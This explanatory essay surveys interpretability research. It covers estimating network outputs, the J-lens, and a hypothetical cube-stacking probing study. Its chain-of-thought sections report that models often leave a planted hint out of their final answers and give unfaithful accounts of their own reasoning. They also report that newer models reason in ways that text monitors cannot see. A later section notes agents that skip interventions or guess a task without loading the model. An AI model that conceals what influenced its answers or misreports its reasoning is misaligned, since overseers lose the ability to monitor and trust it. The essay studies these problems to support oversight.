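The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wants estimates rather than guarantees. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes its goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting the results. If the true share of "yes" answers is p, the estimate's average squared error after n runs is p(1 − p)/n.

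Suppose that, in the XOR network's inputs, a is 1 in 10% of cases and b, independently, is 1 in 20%. Someone who understands the network can calculate that its output is 1 in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), while an estimate from running it on 100 random inputs will typically be off by about four percentage points.

The Center's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents it as the idea that anything we can estimate by sampling, we should be able to estimate at least as well from the network's structure. The talk suggests that this could formally define mechanistic interpretability. The test is attractive because people don't have to agree on the right parts or on which description sounds most natural.

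The best result so far is for networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through the network, without running any particular input. The method clearly beats sampling when the layers are wide. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling. The method makes estimates of this kind layer by layer.

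This is a real achievement, but networks with random weights are an easier case than trained ones because they contain no learned algorithm to explain. Training makes neurons depend on each other in complicated ways, and an estimate that doesn't account for this could be badly wrong. A good method for trained networks would probably need extra information about what they had learned. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on the Center's research, describes a method in which a program learns this information, as a string of bits, while the network is being trained.

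### Does anyone have to understand the explanation?

A string of bits could pass the Center's test even if no person could read it. It might meet the definition of a mechanistic explanation and be very useful. Similarly, in 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map by checking well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians know the theorem is true, but many would still like a proof that shows why.

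Ayonrinde and Jaburi define understanding as grasping an accurate explanation. They point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but doesn't usually help anyone understand it. That seems right. If only a program can use an explanation, people can have good reason to trust its predictions, but they don't understand the model.

This matters in practice because people have to decide what to ask. A program might correctly predict how often a model puts the laptop on the eggs, and how removing a certain feature would change that. But someone with only the program would have to think of asking about a flat but flexible object, such as a rubber mat, to find out that it might cause trouble. A person who knew that the model relied on a rule about flat objects could see this at once.

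No one knows whether people could follow a complete explanation of a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a system like a neural network, or most of it in the weak form, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The main threat to this view is that a model may rely on concepts nobody could translate into human terms, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts.

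Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the principle is true, and there is little evidence for it. People can follow the circles in the modular-addition network and the curves that Haiku uses to count characters, although a person would do neither task that way. But researchers chose to publish these successes, and a model could contain many other mechanisms that nobody has been able to describe. The principle is also hard to test, because when people fail to understand something, a better explanation might still exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask other researchers to state the principle more precisely before trying to prove or refute it.

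## Can a model's own words tell us how it reasoned?

The easiest way to get an explanation that people can follow is to ask the model for one. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a language model learns to write explanations the same way it learns to write anything else, by predicting text, so an explanation can sound right without accurately describing the computation that produced the answer.

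### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose rhymes they had studied with attribution graphs. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Two paths had worked in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

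Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The rough estimate doesn't have to be very good, because anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and Haiku's description was partly right, since it did look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. Neither path carries a 1, and the tens digit came from the rough estimate.

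Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to explain addition from the many descriptions of carrying digits in its training text. It learned to add by being trained to get sums right, which didn't require its method to match its explanations.

The explanation also leaves out how widely Haiku uses the last-digit path. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in some academic citations too. Haiku uses it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

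Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, so it can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes first, and the model uses it as input when producing the answer. It is therefore more likely to be relevant, but it may still omit factors that affected the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding a known influence to the prompt. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours B, which is wrong. If a model answers C without the note and B with it, the note probably changed the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the note.

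*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, as judged by a Claude Sonnet model. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Newer models may acknowledge hints more often, since the rate was only 74.8% for DeepSeek's older R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3% compared with 56.3% for its older QwQ-32B. But two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend. The rates also depend on the judging method, since a second automatic method gave an average of 82.6%.

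Users who read only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two kinds of text in 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answer left out the hint about two-thirds of the time, usually after the chain of thought had mentioned it. The study detected mentions by searching the chain of thought for keywords, which probably makes the models look more open about using the hint than they were. A model that wrote "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose B because of the hint would still count as having mentioned it.

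Even a perfect score would show only that a model reports one kind of influence. The model could acknowledge the professor's note but still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, as Haiku did when explaining how it added numbers. These tests also work only when researchers already know the cause. Nobody knows what led GPT-4 to arrange the eggs in a square, so researchers can't check whether its text left out the main reason.

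### More reasoning without text

A chain of thought can also become less useful if the model writes down less of its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reading chains of thought was a promising but imperfect way to detect when a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this method might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

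GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, became the main example of this concern. According to safety researchers cited in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The article adds that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 warning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a wider dilemma, in which models may be becoming both safer and harder to monitor.

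The technique is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. An ordinary transformer can perform only as many sequential steps as it has layers. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back at a later token. Loops let the model perform more steps before it has to write anything.

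Ordinary improvements have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links reasoning without a chain of thought to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before further training could do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026) collected evidence of the same strong correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

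OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains, which could make it easier for the model to leave something out. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The remaining text may be no less faithful. A strong model may answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning because it doesn't need to, but still write an accurate plan for a hard one. The problem is that more and more tasks are becoming easy enough for models to do without written reasoning.

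Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) measures how uncertain someone would be about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) measures how uncertain they would be afterward. If two answers seem equally likely beforehand and the chain of thought shows which one the model will give, it provides one bit of information. The method made chains of thought easier to monitor in three models whose chains had deteriorated for different reasons, and also in models whose chains had not deteriorated.

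That is useful for monitoring, but a chain of thought can predict the output without explaining it. A reader who sees "I'll put the book at the bottom" knows where the model will put the book, but not why it chose that position.

### Reading words that the model doesn't write

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons, looks for words in the activations instead of the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and published it in July. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate

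J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a matrix that records how much each number in h_final would change if someone nudged each number in h. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts, so that J reflects the usual effect of an activation and not its effect in one particular text. They then read an activation with

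lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here W_U is the model's own output matrix, "norm" is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the tokens' scores into probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words, "ant" and "spider". W_U uses the first number as the score for "ant" and the second as the score for "spider". At a middle layer, h is (3, 1). If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, J h is (1, 3), and the lens gives "spider" a probability of 88%, ignoring the rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and would wrongly decode the same activation as "ant".

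Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed it in the middle layers. To check whether the model used it, they swapped how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

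On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. This is some evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8" and the swap simply changes the answer.

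The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 and then 49.

A model's output can be completely unrelated to what it is computing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

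### A small part of the activations

In the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions are active at any one position. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that such a small set of directions can describe its J-space component. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations (how much they differ from one case to another). The lens therefore doesn't capture most of what varies inside the model, though *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, points out that the share of variance isn't the share of information.

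This small part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They represented each concept by the average activation it produced, which they split into a J-space component, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one item's J-space component for another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders and scaled the change to the same size.

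So a model's report of what it is representing can depend on the right internal information, but its report of how it reached an answer can still be wrong, as in the addition case. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this with people, who often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

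The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with a passage in Spanish and with a text whose lines had a limited width. They swapped "Spanish" for "French", or numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
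| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | About the right place | The same place |

The line-breaking result is especially useful because researchers had already traced how Haiku 3.5 counts characters. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, so someone relying on the lens would have missed one of the best-understood mechanisms in any commercial model.

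### What fails without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next.

With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero when the suppression covered the widest band. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

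The model's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text then stores intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, the chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model relies on what it has written.

The swaps are better evidence than this broad suppression, because they change one concept and predict a specific new answer.

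Performance on trivia questions also got worse, although recalling one fact looks like a simple step. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks depend on the J-space.

They also describe several limits of the lens itself:

- It has one direction per token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words.
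- It gives a list of words without showing how they are related.
- Some readings make no sense, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.
- It doesn't show how information gets into the J-space.

### Doubts and replications

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, and much of the discussion concerned global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark, but noted that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items human working memory is usually thought to hold. Later analyses suggested that the 25 words usually express only a few distinct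 ideas.

A more important question for explaining a model's reasoning is whether the J-space is a single system. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that far more of the network's components read from and write to J-space directions than ordinary ones, in some places about a hundred times as many. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, reply that the lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so one should expect it to find influential directions, which might have little else in common. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but aren't convinced that these form a single system.

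Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing. Nanda expects the lens to suggest useful hypotheses, but also to miss things and produce false positives. Nanda also says the lens finds the variables in a computation, not the algorithm. If 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order, we learn which intermediate results the model reached, but not how it multiplied 21 by 2.

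With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results were mixed:

- The multilingual experiments replicated, as did a test in which the model has to recognise a misspelled word.
- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction.
- On questions with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related.
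- The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The general idea therefore has some support outside Anthropic, but the evidence for step-by-step silent reasoning, which matters most here, still comes mainly from Claude. *J-Space* reports a small, encouraging test on Google's Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about an animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test read the activations without changing them.

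Results from Qwen also suggest that the lens may miss some concepts if it can show only English tokens. Some of Qwen's Chinese tokens express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean", and the lens showed these on ambiguous sentences, including the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When Nanda's team pushed the activations away from those tokens, Qwen missed the pun and praised the egg's nutritional value. The team chose its examples by hand and calls the result preliminary.

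The less noisy version of the lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey shows intermediate steps more reliably, but it still produces a list of single tokens.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid that restriction by describing an activation in ordinary prose. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals, announced a collaboration with Anthropic on them in May. Like a sparse autoencoder, such a system compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a piece of text. One part, E, turns the activation h into a description, and another part, D, turns the description back into an activation. The aim is to make the error small:

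error = ‖h − D(E(h))‖²

A good description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. It can also express relations that a list of words can't, such as "the laptop rests on the eggs".

The descriptions can still be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may confabulate details that have no basis in the activations. The error formula helps to explain why. Suppose an activation represents eggs and a laptop but not which is on top. The description might add that the laptop is on top, because that is a likely thing to write about a stack. If D ignores the extra detail, the error stays the same, so a description can have low error and still contain false statements.

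One check is to delete a statement from the description and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it doesn't, the statement probably wasn't needed. Even a statement needed to rebuild the activation might describe information the model never uses.

Nanda considers natural language autoencoders a decent technique but isn't fully convinced that they can detect when a model has recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues used the autoencoders' descriptions as a reference when they evaluated how well the J-lens detects this. Agreement between the two methods is some evidence that both work, but Nanda notes that both rely on how the model represents words, so they could share some errors.

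### A stable platform for the bottle

GPT-4 wrote that the laptop would provide a stable platform for the next layer. This may describe a step in its computation, or GPT-4 may have written it because people write such things about stacks, just as they write "carried the 1" about sums. The remark can't have caused the choice to put the laptop on the eggs, because GPT-4 had already written that step. It could have influenced the next step, because the model could read "stable platform" when it wrote where to put the bottle.

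GPT-4's mistaken claim that the nail's sharp tip would keep it in place is a reason for caution in using a model's explanation to learn how it reasoned. If GPT-4 had worked out what was holding the nail up, its explanation didn't use that information.

A J-lens reading might have shown a word such as "support" while GPT-4 was choosing the order, but not which object supports which. If GPT-4 handled stability as Sonnet 4.5 handles line lengths, the lens might have shown nothing about stability.

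## How could one find out how a model solves a stacking problem?

The study below illustrates how researchers could tell whether a model works out where the weight of a stack lies. Nobody has run it, and every result given for stacks is hypothetical. It needs a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues studied.

### Problems that separate the methods

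Three equal cubes, each 10 cm wide, are stacked so that each sits 4 cm further right than the one below. The centres of the top two cubes are 4 cm and 8 cm to the right of the bottom cube's centre, so their combined centre of mass is 6 cm to the right of it. The bottom cube extends only 5 cm from its centre, so the stack falls. Someone who checked only neighbouring pairs would conclude that it stands, because the centre of each upper cube is over the cube below.

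Let a be the middle cube's shift relative to the bottom one, and b the top cube's shift relative to the middle one, with shifts to the left counted as negative. The combined centre of mass of the top two is at

m = (a + (a + b)) / 2 = a + b/2

The stack stands if b and m are both between −5 and 5. The pairwise rule checks a and b instead. Another shortcut, the top-cube rule, only checks whether the top cube's centre, at a + b, is over the bottom cube. Five problems separate the three methods:

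| Middle cube (a) | Top cube (b) | Combined centre (m) | Full criterion | Pairwise rule | Top-cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right | 4 right | 6 | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| 4 right | 4 left | 2 | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| 2 right | 4 right | 4 | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| 6 right | 4 left | 4 | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| 7 right | 3 left | 5.5 | Falls | Falls | Stands |

The researcher would write a few hundred problems like these, ask for a one-word answer, and record the logit for "falls" minus the logit for "stands". If the answers match the pairwise column across many versions, the model isn't applying the full criterion. If the model relies on recall of similar texts, its answers should depend more on the wording than on the numbers. For instance, the model might do better with bricks than with cubes, because physics textbooks often discuss how far a pile of bricks can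 lean. Answers that match the full criterion could come from either a model of the scene or a memorised formula, so the later steps would still be necessary.

Equal cubes keep the arithmetic easy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models that wrote out little or no reasoning were excellent at comparing numbers, adding them and taking averages, but very poor at multiplication. Cubes of different weights would require multiplication, so a wrong answer might only show that the model can't multiply.

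Irrelevant details can also affect a model even when it answers correctly. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a kinetic-energy problem that also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. The model answered correctly for all four floor areas, but the right answer was about 2.8 times less likely with the largest area than with the smallest. They used a computer algebra program to prove that such details couldn't affect the answers, and they fixed the threshold for a meaningful change before training any probes. A stacking study could apply the same method to the height of the table.

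### Looking for the combined centre

Next, the researcher would train linear probes to read a, b, m and the verdict from the activations. The full criterion requires m, while the pairwise rule needs only the two shifts. The last token of the prompt is a good place to start, because *All for One* (2025) found that models complete mental arithmetic there, using information transferred from earlier tokens.

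A successful probe for m would be weak evidence, though. If one probe reads a as w_a · h and another reads b as w_b · h, then

(w_a + w_b/2) · h = a + b/2 = m

So a linear probe can read m from any activations that contain both shifts, even if the model never combines them. One can check for this by training probes for combinations that the model has no reason to calculate, such as a − b/2. If those probes work just as well, the model may only be storing the two shifts. If probes can read m at a place where they can't read a or b, the model has probably combined them.

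The researcher also needs to compare the probes with probes trained on random labels, as in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The random labels should preserve any shortcut the probes could use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in the text, to check that its probes detect more than position. In the stacking study, the researcher could shuffle verdicts only among problems with the same wording.

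Scoring each type of problem separately also helps. When Mishra and colleagues tested a probe on 15 new groups of problems, it scored 0.82 overall, where 0.5 is chance, but only about 0.67 to 0.69 within each type, because part of its overall success came from telling the types apart.

Even then, the model may not use the information the probe detects. According to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes can tell from a model's activations which of two numbers is larger, even in models that often get the same comparison wrong in their written answers.

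### Changing one shift

Patching tests whether the model uses the shifts, and the researcher should write down the predicted answers beforehand. Suppose the original problem is "4 right, 4 right", and the researcher replaces the model's activations for the second shift with those from "7 right, 3 left". Both stacks fall, but a "4 right, 3 left" stack stands, because its combined centre is at 2.5 cm. If the model applies the full criterion, the patch should change its answer from "falls" to "stands". If the patch only copied the other problem's answer, the model would still answer "falls". A model that used the pairwise rule would answer "stands" both before and after the patch.

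The top-cube rule also predicts a change to "stands" here, so the researcher needs a second patch. This patch could take the first shift from "2 right, 7 right", a tower that falls because the top cube tips off the middle one. The combination is then "2 right, 4 right". The full criterion predicts "stands", but the top-cube rule predicts "falls", because the top cube's centre is 6 cm to the right of the bottom cube's.

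Patching the words for a shift before the first layer has the same effect as retyping the prompt, so it reveals nothing new. The useful patches are in later layers, especially at the last token, where the researcher could change only the direction that the probe found for m. The results of these patches can be misleading in several ways.

**The direction may exaggerate the effect.** Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it. Suppose two problems differ in their activations by Δ = (1, 0), and the answer depends on the activations through w = (1, 1). Replacing everything changes the answer's score by w · Δ = 1. Replacing only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

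(w · d)(d · Δ)

For the direction halfway between w and Δ, this is about 1.21, because the patch leaves out the −0.21 that the rest of the activation would have contributed. If w is (0, 1), the full patch has no effect, but the halfway direction still gives 0.5. Methods that learn a direction by rewarding a large effect tend to find directions like these. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing each result with the result of patching the whole activation at the same place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which described the second case earlier, suggests removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checking whether the patch still works.

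**The patched activations may be unnatural.** If a model's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such activations can trigger pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so appear to confirm a false hypothesis. In the stacking study, the researcher can check for this by typing in "4 right, 3 left" and comparing the resulting activations with the patched ones.

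**The direction of the patch matters.** A stack stands only if the top cube stays on the middle one and the top two stay on the bottom one. In "6 right, 6 right", both checks fail, so patching in a pass for one of them leaves the answer at "falls", and the part of the model that does that check looks unimportant. Patching in a failure of either check for a stack that stands does change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this general problem and notes that the reverse happens when either of two parts is enough by itself.

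**Patching can only show where the model uses information that differs between the prompts.** Swapping "right" for "left" can't reveal where the model uses the width of the cubes, so the researcher would have to vary the width too, for example by making the cubes 14 cm wide, so that "4 right, 4 right" stands. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the results can also depend on the choice of score and how researchers alter the prompt, so it would be sensible to try more than one of each.

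### Finding the parts and removing them

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole layers, then moving on to single attention heads and neurons, and finally patching the connection between two parts. Suppose this search finds a few heads that seem to bring b to the last token, where the model adds half of it to a. Without b/2, m equals a, so ablating those heads should make the model answer "stands" in the first row of the table and "falls" in the fourth, as the pairwise rule does. It should not affect problems with two cubes. If the model gets worse at everything, either the heads do something more general or the ablation has damaged the model.

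Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 groups of problems in which an irrelevant number strongly affected Qwen's confidence. Ablating four heads in one layer removed the effect and, on average, produced an opposite one 87% as large, so the heads probably do more than carry the irrelevant number. Random changes of the same size removed only about 2% of the original effect.

Removing random directions is an essential comparison in ablation experiments. *JLence*, a reproduction of the Jacobian lens on small open models, removed 40 of the lens's main directions from a 9-billion-weight model, and its performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6%. Removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%, so the lens's directions mattered only slightly more than random ones.

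The researcher should also ablate heads in groups, because other parts of the model may compensate when only one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

### New stacks and the egg puzzle

The researcher would then stop adjusting the explanation and test it on new problems. Some should change only the wording, such as planks instead of cubes or millimetres instead of centimetres, and others should change the calculation. Three cubes, each shifted 3 cm from the one below, stand because m is 4.5. If a fourth cube is added with the same shift, the combined centre of the upper three is at 6 cm, so the stack falls. If the model only ever averages two cubes, it should get this wrong.

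The next test is a simplified egg puzzle in which the eggs are glued in place, with the outer ones again 6 cm from the laptop's middle, but the laptop and bottle now weigh the same. If the bottle is 10 cm off centre, their combined centre of mass is 5 cm from the middle and the laptop stays level. If the bottle is 14 cm off centre, the combined centre is 7 cm from the middle and the laptop tips. If patching the direction for m from a cube problem changes the model's answer here, the model probably uses the same quantity in both problems.

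The answer to the original puzzle is a plan, which is harder to score. The researcher could supply the first two steps, the book and the eggs, and measure how likely the model is to name the laptop next. If ablating the parts that handle m doesn't change that likelihood, the model can choose the order without them. That seems the most likely result, because the puzzle includes no measurements to average.

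### Mixed methods and written calculations

A model may use two methods at once, as the small XOR network did. Suppose the full criterion changes the score for "falls" by 3 points, up or down, and the pairwise rule changes it by 2. "7 right, 3 left" would get a score of 5, because both methods predict a fall, but "4 right, 4 right" would get 1, because the pairwise rule predicts that the stack will stand. Every answer would still be right, so accuracy alone would not reveal the pairwise rule. Ablating the parts responsible for that rule should change both scores to 3.

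Many current models would write out "(4 + 8) / 2 = 6" before answering. The researcher could change the 6 to a 4 and let the model continue. If it still answers "falls" without correcting the number, it probably wasn't relying on what it had written. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a method that patches the activations at one token of the written reasoning into a run in which the model has to answer directly. In the stacking study, the activations at "6" might be enough to make the model answer "falls".

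With a closed model, outsiders can only vary the prompts and, if the developer shows it, study the written reasoning. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) mentions one way to study that reasoning, which is to have a model rewrite parts of it many times to find the steps that matter. The model's answers to the cube problems can still rule out a possible explanation of how it solves them, but only the developer could carry out the later stages of the investigation.

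### How much of this AI agents can do

AI agents can already carry out many of these steps, but they often skip or misread the most important tests. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 small transformers whose circuits were already known. When agents had to observe, form a hypothesis and test it by intervention, the best ones identified the general role of 79% of the parts and the overall task of 83% of the networks. Claude Code, a general coding agent free to choose its own procedure, intervened in only 15 of 31 cases. In four, it guessed the task from examples without loading the network.

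Results also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described eight of the ten parts of a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, while Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described only one. Gemini often treated a signal that merely correlated with the answer as a cause of it, the mistake the patching step is meant to prevent.

Agents have more trouble finding the parts of a model that change its output than the parts that respond to a topic. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search for sparse autoencoder features that represent particular concepts. The best agent's features distinguished relevant from irrelevant texts almost as well as features chosen by experts (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). For steering the model's output towards the concept, the best agent score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents often designed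 sensible comparisons but then misinterpreted the measurements.

Success on published circuits can be misleading, because an agent may remember the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six such tasks. The published answers can also be unreliable. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. Nobody has published a circuit for stacking, so an agent would have less to remember.

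The most ambitious system runs whole studies, from hypothesis to verification. In *Mechanist* (2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues had it test the main claims of 16 papers without access to the papers. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis. Wang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes another agent, which checked 30 interpretability studies by reading them and running their code, and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

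Newer models will probably do better than the ones in these tests. An agent could already write the cube problems, train the probes and run hundreds of patches. The researcher would still need to set the predictions in advance and check that an intervention supports each causal claim.

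## Why does the lack of explanations matter for controlling models?

Companies release language models without being able to explain most of what the models do. To keep them under control, they rely mainly on tests, and on further training when a test reveals a problem. The argument that this gives only weak control has five steps:

1. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.
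2. Their tests cover a small share of the situations the model will meet.
3. Without knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour, they have little basis for predicting it in other situations.
4. They can therefore miss a dangerous ability, or an aim that conflicts with their own.
5. When they do find a problem, they may fix the cases they found and leave the cause in place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of this argument in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but don't design the result. They therefore can't meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and they struggle to rule it out.

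The first step is hard to dispute. Nobody programmed GPT-4 to stack eggs, and Microsoft's researchers had to ask it to find out that it could. Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Some evidence for it comes from the model that judged its training towers almost perfectly but did poorly on photographs of real ones, though nothing in its first score indicated that it would. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers could predict the mistakes of the small bracket-closing model on long lists from its mechanism.

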